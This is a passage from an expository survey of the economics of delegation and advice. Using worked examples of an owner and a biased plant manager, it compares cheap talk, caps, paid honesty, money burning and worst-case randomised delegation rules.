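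They return to the uniform-quadratic example, but now the expert learns about the state by running tests. Each test succeeds with probability θ, so if demand is 0.7, a market test succeeds 70% of the time. After k successes in n tests, the best estimate of the state is (k + 1)/(n + 2), and the expected loss from the remaining uncertainty is

1/(6(n + 2)).

If the owner delegates, the manager runs the same number of tests as the owner would if she had to pay for them herself. His bias affects which plant he builds, but not the value of information to him.

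Suppose a test costs 0.001 and the manager's bias is 0.01. The owner would run 11 tests, and so would a manager with the right to decide. If he only advises her, she can insist on 48 tests by ignoring his advice if he runs any other number. The tests cost him 0.048, but he prefers this to having her build a plant of size 0.5 without his advice.

| Arrangement | Number of tests | Owner's loss, including any tests she pays for |
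|---|---|---|
| She runs the tests and decides | 11 | 0.0238 |
| Full delegation | 11 | 0.0129 |
| Advice without a threat | 11 | 0.0128 |
| Advice with a threat to ignore him | 48 | 0.0033 |

Advice is slightly better than delegation even without the threat, because the manager reports his results honestly and the owner corrects for his bias. The manager is honest because he has so little information. After 11 tests, neighbouring results lead to plants that differ in size by 1/13, or about 0.077, so exaggerating would change the size too much to benefit a manager with a bias of 0.01. With more than 48 tests, the differences would be small enough for him to gain by exaggerating.

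The threat is credible in that cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which she ignores him. Still, a chief executive may find it hard to explain to her board why she ignored a competent report based on 47 tests.

American courts do make such threats. Argenziano and colleagues cite the Federal Rules of Evidence, which require expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts or data. A judge who finds that it doesn't will typically disqualify the expert rather than allow limited testimony.

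An adviser may do extra research even if the principal can't see how much he has done. Suppose a test costs 1/35 and the manager's bias is 0.05. One test would reduce the owner's loss by 1/36, which is less than it costs, so neither she nor a manager with the right to decide would run any. But if the manager only advises, and the owner expects him to have run one test, she builds a plant of size 2/3 when he reports a success and 1/3 when he reports a failure. If he skipped the test, he would still have to report a success or a failure, and the plant would probably be far from the right size. He therefore runs the test. The owner loses 0.056, compared with 0.083 if she decides alone and 0.086 if she delegates.

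He would skip the test if he could say "I don't know" and get a plant of size 0.5. Similarly, financial analysts who rate shares on a fixed scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy" can't adjust the scale to how much they have learned. The owner could also get this result by delegating and permitting only plants of size 1/3 and 2/3.

These results require a small bias. *A Numerical Analysis of Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Squintani and Severinov, 2011) calculates the best arrangement for a range of biases and costs. Advice is best when the bias is small, and delegation is best in a fairly narrow middle range. When the bias is large, the principal should do the research and make the decision herself. If the expert already knew the state, delegation would be best for small biases.

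### Which question the expert studies

An expert also chooses what to learn about. For example, a consultant may care more about the short-term effects of a change, while the firm that hires him cares more about the long-term effects. Deimen and Szalay (2019), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, find that a consultant with the right to decide learns only which change is best for himself. If he can only advise, he may also study what is best for the firm.

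In this model, research is free, and the expert chooses how precisely to study each question. The principal's and the expert's ideal changes both average zero and have the same variance. Their correlation, a, measures how closely the two parties' interests align. Under delegation, the expert learns his own ideal change exactly and carries it out. The principal's loss is then 2(1 − a) times the variance.

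Suppose a is 0.7. If an adviser studied only his own ideal change, the principal would want to scale his recommendation down by 30%, so his advice would be vague. If he studied only her ideal change, his best estimate of his own would be 70% of hers, so she would want to scale his recommendation up. By learning her ideal change exactly and his own only roughly, he can make the two effects cancel. His recommendation is then the best estimate of both ideal changes, so he has no reason to distort it and she follows it exactly.

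Her loss is then (1 − a) times the variance, which is half her loss under delegation. When a is 0.7, she loses 0.3 times the variance with advice and 0.6 times the variance with delegation. The expert loses as much as she does, because he no longer knows exactly what he wants.

The expert accepts this ignorance only if biased advice would work badly enough. The 2018 version of Deimen and Szalay's paper shows that this depends on how common extreme states are. If all states in a range are equally likely, vague advice about his own ideal change still conveys at least 75% of what he knows, so he studies only that question and accepts the loss of information. With the long-tailed Laplace distribution, the share can be as low as 50%, and he is indifferent between studying only his own question and both. If he then chooses what is better for the principal, advice beats delegation for every a between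 0 and 1. If extreme states are more common still, he strictly prefers to study both questions.

The principal must be able to see which questions the expert studies, though not what he finds. Otherwise, if she believed his advice was unbiased, he could secretly learn his own ideal change and recommend it, and she would follow the recommendation. She would expect this and discount his advice, so he would have no reason to study her question. Deimen and Szalay think the condition is realistic for an in-house consultant, since a firm can easily see which files he requests. He would want the firm to see them, because that makes his advice more persuasive.

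The principal should also commit to asking for advice before the agent starts gathering information. If she waits to see what he has studied before choosing between advice and delegation, he may study her question just enough to make her willing to delegate. This happens with the Laplace distribution when a is below 2/3. If a is 0.5, her loss is 0.75 times the variance, compared with 0.5 times if she had committed to advice.

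### Ruling out the safe choice

Delegation can lead an agent to do less research if he already knows of an option he likes. In the example of the plant sites, suppose the manager knows of a site near his home that is worth 0.6 to him but would lose the company money. If he can choose it, research gains him only 0.4, and his chance of learning about the other sites is 27%, compared with 40% when the owner decides. Aghion and Tirole's remedy is to forbid that site.

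*The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) shows that forbidding a safe option can be worthwhile even when both parties like it. Suppose demand is weak with probability 3/8, middling with probability 1/4 and strong with probability 3/8. The owner and the manager agree that these call for a small, a medium and a large plant, respectively. Each loses 4 if the plant is one size off and 16 if two sizes off.

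| Permitted plants | Each party's loss if he doesn't know demand | Each party's loss if he does | His gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, medium, large | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Small, large | 7 | 1 | 6 |

If the owner bans the medium plant, an uninformed manager has to choose the small or large plant without knowing demand, while an informed one is worse off only if demand is middling. The ban makes him do the research if it costs him between 3 and 6. Counting his research cost, the owner and manager together gain from the ban if that cost is between 3 and 4, and the owner can compensate him for part of it.

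Szalay gives the example of a judge who must acquit or convict even when the evidence is inconclusive. A compromise verdict would give the judge less reason to study the case closely. The ban works only if the principal sticks to it, even though both would prefer the safe option once the agent has failed to learn anything. Courts avoid this problem because nobody can change the law for each trial. A ban is not always worthwhile, however. An agent who cares a lot about the decision will do the research anyway, while one who cares very little would need restrictions that do more harm than his research would justify.

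Ball and Gao add a bias toward larger actions. In their model, the agent's effort determines the probability that he learns the state exactly. If he doesn't, he learns nothing. In the uniform-quadratic example with a bias b of at most 1/4, the best delegation set always has a cap, as well as a gap around the action he would choose without research. The cap is higher than 1 − b, the best cap for an agent who already knows the state, because the extra freedom to act on what he learns gives the agent more reason to do the research.

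Suppose the manager's bias is 0.1 and the owner forbids plants between 0.5 and 0.7, keeping the cap at 0.9. A manager who has learned nothing would like to build 0.6. The two ends of the gap are equally good for him, so he is willing to build 0.5, which is what she wants when nobody knows demand. The gap therefore raises her payoff by 0.01 whenever his research fails. When it succeeds, the gap lowers her payoff by only 0.0007 on average, so she would benefit from the gap even if he worked no harder, as long as he failed more than once in sixteen attempts. The gap also raises his gain from learning by about 12%.

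With a large enough bias, the best set may instead be an interval capped below the action an uninformed agent would choose. If research is very expensive, it can even help to permit one isolated action that is too large for both parties in every state. The agent takes that action only when he learns that the state is very high, and being able to take it then gives him another reason to do the research.

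### When a biased agent is better than an unbiased one

The gap works so well in this example because the manager is biased. If he were unbiased, he and the owner would both want a plant of size 0.5 when neither knew demand, so any gap that punished him for staying uninformed would hurt her equally. With a small bias, they want different sizes when demand is unknown, so she can forbid the size he prefers and still allow the one she prefers.

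Ball and Gao prove that the principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one if losses are quadratic, the odds are symmetric and the cost of effort meets a further condition. Under that further condition, she would want a gap in the permitted actions even for an unbiased agent, who would then choose too low an action whenever his research failed. With a slightly biased agent, she can move the whole set of permitted actions up a little, which brings his uninformed choice closer to hers. That gain outweighs the harm from his biased decisions when he is informed.

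The benefit is modest, however. With the cost function that Ball and Gao use in the uniform-quadratic example, her preferred bias never exceeds about 0.045. Near its peak, her gain from having the best bias instead of none is about 0.0007, compared with a loss of 0.083 if she decided alone.

*Optimally Biased Expertise* gives a different reason to choose an agent who disagrees with the principal. Suppose a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies. Both want the policy that works, but the president is 90% sure the first one will. A minister who was equally sure would see little point in investigating. A more doubtful minister would learn more, though the president would think her minister chose the second policy too readily. *Optimally Biased Expertise* finds that the minister's odds should be the square root of the president's. Her odds are 9 to 1, so the minister's should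 be 3 to 1, or 75% sure of the first policy. This result doesn't depend on how hard it is to gather information.

Unlike in Szalay's example, restricting the minister's choice doesn't help here. The medium plant in that example was a compromise that was never far wrong but seldom exactly right. In this model, a policy either works or fails, so the safest policy is also the one most likely to be right, and forbidding it would do more harm than good.

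Advice and delegation can also work equally well in this model. Suppose the minister's research leaves him 90% sure of the second policy. He started at 3 to 1 for the first and ended at 9 to 1 for the second, so his evidence shifted the odds by a factor of 27. The president trusts the evidence but started at 9 to 1 for the first policy, so she ends at 3 to 1 for the second. She therefore follows his recommendation even if she kept the right to decide.

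## Is it better to pay for honest advice?

The owner can pay the manager to tell the truth, but she usually loses more this way than by letting him build the plant he wants. In the uniform-quadratic example, where b is the manager's bias, she loses b on average by paying for full honesty if she cannot fine him, but only b² by delegating fully. When b is 0.1, her loss from paying for honesty is ten times her loss from delegating.

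### The price of full honesty

Suppose the owner promises the manager a payment that depends on the report, then builds the plant that is best for her if the report is true. Payments are on the same scale as losses, so a payment of 0.01 is as bad for her as building a plant that is $1 million too large.

An honest manager gets a plant that is smaller than his ideal by b. If he exaggerates demand by a small amount x, the plant moves closer to his ideal and he gains about 2bx. To remove this gain, the payment must fall by 2b for each unit by which the reported state rises. The cheapest such schedule that never goes below zero pays

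2b(1 − m)

for a report of m. A manager who reports no demand receives 2b, and one who reports the strongest possible demand receives nothing. Since all states are equally likely, the average payment is b. Under this schedule, a report of m in state θ leaves him worse off than honesty by (m − θ)², so large lies do not pay either.

To get fully honest advice, the owner pays the manager most for the reports he least wants to make. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, derives this payment schedule and shows that full delegation is better for her than paying for full honesty. Even unpaid advice is better than paying, since her expected loss from it is about b/3 when the bias b is small, a third of what she would pay for full honesty.

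### Paying for some of the truth

The owner can do better by paying only for some reports. Krishna and Morgan look for the best contract when the owner can commit to payments but not to decisions. An investment bank, for example, may advise a chief executive under a contract that sets its fee for each possible deal but leaves her free to choose among them.

They prove that buying full honesty is always possible but never optimal, even when states are not equally likely or losses are not quadratic. If the bias is 0.1 and the owner stops paying for exact reports in the top tenth of states, the manager says only that the state is above 0.9, and the owner builds a plant of size 0.95. Her average loss from the missing detail is less than 0.0001.

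In state 0.9, however, this vague report now gives the manager a plant of 0.95, which he likes better than 0.9, so the owner would have to pay him only 0.0075 for an exact report, compared with 0.02 before. Every payment for a lower report falls by the same 0.0125. In total, the owner saves about 0.012 by giving up information that was worth less than 0.0001.

When the manager's bias is 0.1, the owner's best contract is to pay for exact reports in states up to 0.2. The payment is 0.05 in state 0 and falls to 0.01 in state 0.2. In higher states, the manager gives unpaid advice, saying only whether the state is below or above 0.4. The owner spends 0.006 on payments and loses 0.0187 from vague advice, for a total of 0.0247, compared with 0.0308 under unpaid advice alone.

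The principal should pay nothing for imprecise information. Krishna and Morgan prove this for the uniform-quadratic example by fixing the amount she can spend on average. Whatever the amount, she does best to spend all of it on exact reports in the lowest states. They also find that she should pay in at most a quarter of cases.

The table compares the owner's losses, including any payments she makes. The last column assumes she can commit to both payments and decisions.

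| Bias b | Unpaid advice | Full honesty | Best paid advice | Full delegation | Best cap | Best cap with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.1000 | 0.0247 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0085 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.2000 | 0.0499 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0.0280 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0606 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 | 0.0391 |
| 0.35 | 0.0833 | 0.3500 | 0.0755 | 0.1225 | 0.0653 | 0.0582 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.5000 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.0737 |

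Krishna and Morgan conclude that contracting helps most when the conflict is moderate. In the table, payments improve advice by 0.006 at a bias of 0.1, by 0.023 at 0.25 and not at all at 0.5. The gain peaks at 0.25, where unpaid advice has just become worthless. A nearly loyal manager already gives fairly good advice without payment, and paying a very biased one to be honest costs too much.

Full delegation is better than the best paid advice when the bias is below 0.244, and paid advice is better above that. A cap without payments is better than either until the bias reaches 0.5.

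### Adding payments to a cap

An owner who can also commit to decisions should combine payments with a cap. If the bias is at most 1/3, the cap stays at 1 − b, and she pays the manager only in states below b, to build a smaller plant than he wants. With a bias of 0.1, she pays him 0.0075 in state 0 to build a plant of size 0.05 instead of 0.1. She settles for this compromise because paying him to build her ideal plant would cost more.

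Adding the payments to the cap reduces her loss from b² − 4b³/3 to b² − 3b³/2, an improvement of only 2% at a bias of 0.1 and 10% at a bias of 1/3. The payments are more useful when the manager is very biased. A cap alone is useless once the bias reaches 0.5, but Krishna and Morgan find that a cap with payments still helps at any bias below 1.

### When someone else pays the adviser

An adviser is often biased because a third party pays him. Ottaviani's example is a financial adviser who earns a commission from a fund provider but also cares about his client's interests. His bias is the commission rate divided by the weight he gives her interests. Suppose the commission is 2% of the amount invested and he cares a tenth as much about her gain as about his own income. Under Ottaviani's assumptions about risk, he wants the share of her wealth that she invests to be 20 percentage points higher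 than is best for her. If he had to pass the commission on to her and charge a flat fee instead, this bias would disappear.

A provider gains nothing on average by biasing the adviser if all clients allow for the bias. But some naive clients may simply do what the adviser recommends. Ottaviani finds an equilibrium in which an adviser who can't tell which clients are naive exaggerates by his bias, b, divided by the naive share of clients. With a bias of 0.1 and half the clients naive, he recommends investing 20 percentage points too much. Sophisticated clients subtract the exaggeration and learn the exact truth, while naive ones follow the advice and lose 0.04.

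Educating clients can then raise their average loss. If 80% are sophisticated, the adviser exaggerates by 0.5, and the average loss rises from 0.02 to 0.05 because the remaining naive clients do so badly. But the calculation assumes the adviser can recommend investing more than all of a client's wealth, and Ottaviani suspects the result may not hold if the adviser can't.

### Paperwork instead of payments

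A principal who can't use fines may be able to make some actions unpleasant. Economists call it "money burning" when one party bears a loss that doesn't benefit the other. The leading example in *Delegation and nonmonetary incentives* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2017) is bureaucratic procedure in the workplace.

Suppose the owner lets the manager decide but requires paperwork that costs him 2b for each unit of plant size. The manager then builds exactly the plant the owner wants. His incentive is the same as under the payments for full honesty, but now he bears the cost, which averages b. If the paperwork costs the owner nothing and the manager can't quit, no arrangement is better for her.

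Usually the paperwork costs her something too, since somebody has to read the forms and the project has to wait. In the uniform-quadratic example, she should use it only if it costs her less than half of what it costs him. Otherwise a simple cap is best. If k is her cost as a fraction of his, and k lies between b and 1/2, the best paperwork requirement reduces her loss to

b² − b³/(3k(1 − k)).

When the bias is 0.1 and k is 1/4, her loss is 0.0082, compared with 0.0087 under the best cap. The manager can build plants up to $7 million without paperwork, and above that the paperwork burden grows with the plant's size. Unlike a cap, this lets him build a larger plant when demand is very strong. If k is 1/10, her loss falls to 0.0063.

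When the waste harms both sides equally, the calculation is the same as for the lotteries, so waste doesn't improve on a cap either. This also holds for other distributions of the state, as long as the density doesn't fall too steeply as the state rises. Amador and Bagwell give more general conditions under which an interval remains best even if the principal can impose wasteful penalties. *Money burning in the theory of delegation* (Amador and Bagwell, 2020) gives conditions under which she should impose them.

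The owner may also have to raise the manager's salary to keep him in the job. Suppose the raise has to cover everything he loses from the paperwork and from plants that are not his ideal size. Then the paperwork is worthwhile only if an error of a given size costs her more than it costs him, even if the paperwork costs her nothing directly. If an error costs her four times as much as it costs him and his bias is 0.1, her total loss is 0.0347 with the best paperwork requirement, 0.0366 with the best cap and 0.0400 with full delegation.

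She would rather cut his pay for large plants than make him fill in forms, since a pay cut has the same effect on him and she keeps the money. But she can't cut his pay below its legal or practical minimum. Ambrus and Egorov find that when pay has a lower limit, the best contract can include money burning, such as requiring these forms, even if pay can depend on the action.

Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort (2026), in *On The (Relative) Merits of Money Burning For Optimal Contracting*, study a different setting, in which a buyer receives private evidence about a seller's costs after signing the contract and so needs a reason to reveal it honestly. Destroying some of the gains from trade can provide that reason, but they find that this is rarely optimal and should be a last resort.

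An adviser can also burn his own money to make his advice credible. In the uniform-quadratic example, the manager could prove that demand is strong by visibly wasting 2b for each unit of demand he claims. In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik shows that, under a standard condition, the equilibria he considers converge to the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium as the amount the adviser can burn shrinks to zero. This supports the usual assumption that people who rely on advice reach that equilibrium.

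### What decides between paying and delegating

Honest advice is expensive mainly because the owner can't fine the manager. If she could, she might pay him b for reporting no demand and charge him b for reporting the strongest demand, with the payment falling steadily in between. The average payment would be zero. Ottaviani shows that the manager would accept this contract even if he already knew demand, provided that the owner would build a plant of size 0.5 if he refused.

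If he has to accept or refuse before he learns demand, she can even make him pay 1/12 on average, because he too would suffer from her uninformed decision. Delegation is still better for her. She can let him choose the plant but charge him b for each unit of size, so he builds b/2 more than her ideal. This size, halfway between their ideals, minimises their combined loss, and she can collect the benefit by raising the fixed part of the charge. Her payoff is then b²/2 higher than with honest advice.

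Paying for advice also requires a reliable record of what the manager said. If the owner still makes the decision, the contract can't tie the manager's pay to the size of the plant instead. Under the schedule for full honesty, she would save 2b in payments for each unit she added to the plant, so she would build b more than her ideal, which is the size the manager wants.

If a court could verify demand afterwards, the owner could pay a bonus only for accurate reports. A bonus of b² would be enough, because the manager loses b² when the plant is b below his ideal, and lying can gain him at most that much. But if she paid the bonus every time, she would lose as much as under full delegation. Verification lets her get honest reports for much less than b, but it gives her a clear advantage over delegation only if she can also punish false reports or offer a smaller bonus.

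The case for paid advice is strongest when the owner can keep promises about money but not about decisions. When the manager's bias is below 0.244, full delegation is better than paid advice, but only if she can refrain from overruling him. If she can't, her choice is between paid and unpaid advice, and paying something is worthwhile whenever the bias is below 0.5.

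## What if the principal does not know the agent's preferences or the odds?

Until now, the owner has known that her manager wants a plant one million dollars too big. Suppose instead that he is equally likely to be a cautious manager who wants it one million too small, and only he knows which he is. Her loss from letting him decide is still b², because he misses her ideal by b either way, but his advice becomes much better.

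If he asks for a plant of size 0.5, the state is either 0.4 or 0.6. Both are equally likely, so the owner can do no better than to build 0.5. Since she gives him exactly what he asks for, he has no reason to exaggerate. The same holds for any request between b and 1 − b. A request below b would give him away as cautious, so she responds to all such requests with a plant of size b, the average state behind them. Likewise, she never builds more than 1 − b. Her expected loss is

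b² − 4b³/3,

which is also her loss under the best cap when she knows his bias. With a bias of 0.1 in an unknown direction, she loses 0.0087 by asking for advice and 0.0100 by delegating fully. If she knew the direction, advice would cost her 0.0308.

*Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) adds an uncertain bias to the cheap-talk model and finds that the decision-maker may prefer to keep control and ask for advice. This reverses the ranking in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, where the principal knows the bias. Ottaviani had also found that advice can be better when the bias is uncertain.

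The example works because the two possible biases average to zero. If the manager were instead either unbiased or wanted two million too much, the owner would subtract the average bias of one million from most requests for an exact amount. The manager would then ask for more, and his advice would become vague again.

Disclosing a bias can therefore do harm. In the example, forcing the manager to reveal which way he leans would more than triple the owner's loss from advice, and she would then do better to let him decide. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) examines when disclosure rules help the people who rely on experts. One such rule, the US Physician Payments Sunshine Act, requires drug and medical device manufacturers to report their payments to physicians.

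### One cap for every manager

An owner could offer managers a choice of limits to try to learn each manager's bias from his pick. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) finds that she should instead set the same cap for everyone if she dislikes large errors enough, meaning that losses grow with the error raised to a power of 2 or more. The result assumes that all states are equally likely and that the bias is never downward and is unrelated to the state.

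Suppose the manager's bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, and losses are quadratic. If the owner knew the bias, she would set the cap at 0.9 for a bias of 0.1 and at 0.6 for a bias of 0.4. If she doesn't know it, the best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, or about 0.71. This is closer to the cap for the more biased manager because his bias causes her larger losses. Her expected loss with this cap is 0.047, compared with 0.042 if she knew his bias and 0.085 under full delegation.

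She can't just offer two caps, because every manager would take the higher one. To deter the more biased manager from choosing it, she would have to forbid some medium sizes below it. The less biased manager would accept this gap if the lower-cap option ruled out small plants, which he sometimes wants and the more biased manager never does. But a gap makes her errors more variable, and with quadratic losses the added risk outweighs the benefit of telling the managers apart.

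Tanner finds that if the power is below 2 and every possible bias is below 1/2, the principal should let the manager choose between sets of permitted plant sizes. Suppose her loss equals the size of the error. The best single cap in the example is then 0.75, but she does better by offering two sets: anything up to 0.75 except sizes between 0.5 and 0.7, or anything from 0.4 to 0.735. The less biased manager takes the first and the more biased one takes the second. This reduces her expected loss by less than 1%, so a single cap is nearly as good.

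### Ranking many projects

A principal with many similar decisions may not need to know the agent's bias. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) describes a 2014 study by Alexander Frankel of a principal who knows the odds but not the agent's preferences. Frankel judged each rule by its worst-case result and found that the best rules linked the decisions through rankings, budgets or quotas.

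Suppose the manager builds ten plants in markets with independent demand. The owner fixes ten sizes in equal steps, from 1/11 to 10/11, and lets him choose only which market gets which plant. As long as he wants larger plants where demand is stronger, he will assign the largest plant to the market with the strongest demand, the next largest to the next strongest, and so on. Her loss is 1/66 per plant, or about 0.015, however strongly he prefers large plants.

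If the manager overvalues every plant by the same amount, a fixed total budget does better, with a loss of at most 0.0083 per plant. The ranking also works for a manager who dislikes extremes and would use a budget to make all the plants nearly the same size.

### Not knowing how he responds to limits

An owner may know which plant her manager would like best but not what he would build if she forbade it. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) study this kind of ignorance in *Robust Delegation*, judging each delegation set by how badly the principal could do given all the preferences the agent might have. For broad classes of possible preferences, the best set has no gaps.

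In the earlier example, the manager dislikes extremes and moves only a quarter as far from the middle as the owner would. Permitting only plants of size 0.25 and 0.75 reduced her loss from 0.047 to 0.021, assuming he picks whichever size is closer to his ideal. But his ideal always lies between the two, so if he strongly dislikes building too little, he may pick 0.75 even when demand is weak. If he picks the worse size for her in every state, her loss is 0.271, more than three times her loss from deciding alone.

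An interval avoids this danger. If the manager's ideal plant is inside it, he builds that plant. If his ideal is above it, he builds the largest permitted plant, provided only that he prefers larger plants among those smaller than his ideal. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025), in an earlier version of *Robust Delegation*, show that the best interval is the same as when the principal knows the manager's preferences. In the uniform-quadratic example, the cap therefore stays at 1 − b.

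Payments don't help in this setting because the principal cannot rule out that the agent cares almost entirely about money. Such an agent would choose whatever pays most, regardless of the state.

When there are several decisions, the same ignorance can greatly change how much discretion is best. For example, an agency might adjust spending on two programmes. The principal wants to change spending on each programme by only a fraction λ of what the agency wants, and changes in every direction are equally likely. If she knows that the agency will choose the permitted combination closest to its ideal, she should limit the size of the overall change. In a case that Alonso and colleagues work out, the limit is λ/(2 − λ) times the largest change the agency could want, or 43% when λ is 0.6.

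If she doesn't know how the agency trades one programme off against the other, she can't rule out that it will respond to the limit with a very different mix of spending. The rule with the best worst-case outcome then gives the agency full discretion if λ is above 1/2 and none if it is below. So at 0.6 she removes the limit altogether, and at 0.4 she decides alone.

The principal and the agent may also agree completely on some decisions. A department that faces a strict limit on travel might distort its hiring, even though both sides agreed about hiring. Alonso and colleagues find that if the principal and the agent agree on enough decisions, the principal should leave all of them unrestricted. She may then have to permit actions that she would never choose herself.

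### Fixed rules when the odds are unknown

Now suppose the owner knows the manager's preferences but is entering a new market and has no idea how likely each level of demand is. She knows only that the state lies between 0 and 1. *Delegation without Priors* assumes that she judges each rule by her expected loss in the state where that loss is largest.

With a fixed delegation set, the smallest worst-case loss she can guarantee is the smaller of b² and 1/4. If the manager's choice responds to demand, there is some state in which he misses her ideal by at least b. If his choice never changes, she should fix the size at 1/2, which can miss her ideal by as much as 1/2. She should therefore delegate when the bias is below 1/2 and decide alone when it is above.

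She can do better by choosing the delegation set at random. Suppose the bias is 1/2, so no fixed set guarantees a loss below 0.25. With probability 1/3 she allows only a plant of size 0.25, and with probability 2/3 she lets the manager choose any size from 0.5 to 1.

| State | Loss if only 0.25 is allowed | Loss if he chooses from 0.5 to 1 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.2500 | 0.1875 |
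| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.2500 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.1875 |

Each set does badly where the other does well, so the lottery guarantees an expected loss of at most 3/16. This bound applies only to the average over draws. In state 1, one draw in three still leaves her with a loss of 0.5625. The state must also not depend on the draw. If demand always turned out worst for whichever set she had drawn, randomising would gain her nothing.

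### A default, a gap and a random interval

The best rule in *Delegation without Priors* always permits a default plant of size

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1−1/b)).

The owner always forbids plant sizes between a₀ and 2b − a₀. She usually permits an interval of sizes above this gap and draws its lower and upper ends at random. In some draws, she permits only the default. Her worst-case loss is a₀².

When the bias is 1/2, the default is 0.408, the gap runs from there to 0.592, and the worst-case loss is about 0.167. In state 0, the manager wants a plant of 0.5, which is equally far from both ends of the gap, so he is willing to build the default. Without the gap, he would build a plant closer to 0.5, and the owner would lose more in state 0, where the manager's bias does the most harm.

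As demand rises, he becomes willing to jump the gap, first when the lower end of the interval is close and then when it is further away. The average plant size rises from 0.408 in state 0 to 0.75 in state 0.5 and stays there in higher states. The owner's expected loss is the same in state 1 as in every state up to 0.5, and it is lower in the states between 0.5 and 1.

The default must be the same in every draw because randomness in state 0 would only add to her loss. She can't use a random cap for the same reason. If a set without gaps contained both the default and larger plants, it would also contain sizes just above the default, and the manager would choose one of those in state 0.

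The owner can also run the rule in stages. She announces the smallest plant in the interval, and the manager either accepts the default or applies for more. If he applies, a lottery decides whether she grants the application. If she does, he learns the upper limit and chooses a size. He has to know the minimum before he applies, or he might apply and then find it too large. *Delegation without Priors* likens this to the way firms review large projects, which must pass a hurdle before the firm commits much money. The rule could help explain why firms tend to invest either very little or a lot.

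| Bias b | Worst-case loss with the best fixed set | Worst-case loss with the best random rule | Gap above the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | Almost none |
| 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0393 | 0.198 to 0.202 |
| 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0.1041 | 0.323 to 0.377 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.1665 | 0.408 to 0.592 |
| 0.7 | 0.2500 | 0.2228 | 0.472 to 0.928 |

Randomising helps most at a bias of 1/2, where it reduces the worst-case loss by a third. With a fairly loyal manager, whose bias is 0.1, it gains only about $120 if one unit is ten million dollars.

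The rule remains the best one if the owner knows only that the manager's bias is between 0 and b, even if the bias varies with the state in a way she doesn't know. Whatever set of plant sizes she allows, a less biased manager never builds a larger plant than a manager with bias b would. If he builds a smaller one, he does so because it is closer to his own ideal, which makes it closer to hers too. So she never loses more than she would with a manager of bias b. She can't guarantee a smaller loss, because his bias may be b.

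### Biases that vary and averages that are known

The gap can disappear when the disagreement is small at low demand and grows as demand rises. McGovern and colleagues find that the owner should then give the manager his ideal plant when demand is low, since little is at stake. She should use chance to restrain him at intermediate levels of demand and treat all the highest levels alike. According to *Delegation without Priors*, she can do this with a random cap on plant size that always leaves him a certain range of small plants. For example, this is her best rule if he wants a plant of 0.1 plus 1.5 times demand. If he wants 0.5 plus 0.75 times demand, the default and the gap return.

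A manager who dislikes extremes agrees with the owner when demand is moderate, but McGovern and colleagues find that the owner should add randomness even then. If he could get a medium-sized plant for certain, he would ask for it too often when she wants a larger or smaller one.

They also find conditions under which an owner with several decisions should delegate each one separately, because she does not know how the states are related. Frankel found the opposite when she knew the odds. Ranking ten plants, for example, relies on demand being strong in some markets and weak in others. If demand were zero in all ten, the company would still build all ten sizes, and the owner would lose 0.318 per plant. She would do better to fix every plant's size at 0.5.

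The principal's best rule changes if she knows the average state but nothing else about the odds. *Random Cap* (Jia 2026) finds that if this average is higher than the agent's bias, her best rule is to draw a cap at random, tell the agent the cap, and let him choose any action below it.

Suppose the average state is 0.5 and the manager's bias is 0.35. The owner should choose the cap at random, with a 50% chance of 1, about a 12% chance of 0.5, and otherwise a value in between, with higher values more likely. Her worst-case expected loss is then 0.093. The best fixed cap is 0.75, which would raise this loss to 0.113. If she did not know the average state, her worst-case expected loss would be 0.104 even under the best random rule.

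An owner who knows nothing about the odds has to guard against the possibility that demand is nearly always weak. The odds that are worst for her have an average state of exactly a₀, which is always below the bias b, and Jia shows that random caps alone are not enough when the average is below the bias. If the owner knows that the average is 0.5, she can rule out nearly always weak demand and no longer needs a special default to protect her against it.

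### Why the two kinds of ignorance lead to opposite rules

When the owner does not know the odds, she uses a gap because she can predict how the manager will respond to it. With a bias of 1/2, she relies on him to build 0.408 in state 0 rather than 0.592 or more. A manager who would rather build too much than too little might choose the larger plant. Her guarantee would then fail in state 0, where the gap was meant to protect her.

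The owner needs to avoid gaps when she doesn't know how the manager ranks the plants on either side of his ideal. An unknown bias does not cause this problem if he always picks the permitted plant closest to his ideal. McGovern and colleagues note that the result of Alonso and colleagues still holds if the odds are unknown too. A principal who knows neither the agent's ranking nor the odds should therefore choose a set without gaps. But the result covers only fixed sets, so it does not settle whether a lottery over such sets would be better.

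### How much weight to give the worst case

Under the worst-case criterion, only a rule's performance in the worst states matters. Suppose the manager's bias is 1/2 and the owner adopts the rule with the default, the gap and the random interval. If all states turn out to be equally likely, her expected loss is 0.146, compared with 0.083 if she always built a plant of size 0.5. At a bias of 0.35, her expected loss is 0.097 with the same rule and 0.065 with the ordinary cap.

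The criterion also gives full weight to any state she considers possible, however unlikely it is. Suppose she decides that the right plant might cost up to $20 million instead of $10 million. For a manager with a bias of 0.35, the gap then shrinks from about $550,000 to $31,000, and the rule becomes almost the same as full delegation. By contrast, an owner who assigned a tiny probability to these extra states would barely change her rule.

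One defence of the worst-case approach is that the principal may have to set a single rule for many situations, and a worst-case guarantee holds in all of them. Jia gives the example of a policy that applies to several divisions or jurisdictions with different odds, where frequent changes would be costly. *Delegation without Priors* adds that the principal may have too little experience of a market to defend any particular estimate of the odds, even if she does not expect the worst to happen.

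Limits are rarely set by an actual lottery, as Jia acknowledges, although banks have extended credit lines at random in large field experiments. An owner who dislikes the set drawn may also be tempted to draw again, and the guarantee is lost if the manager expects this.

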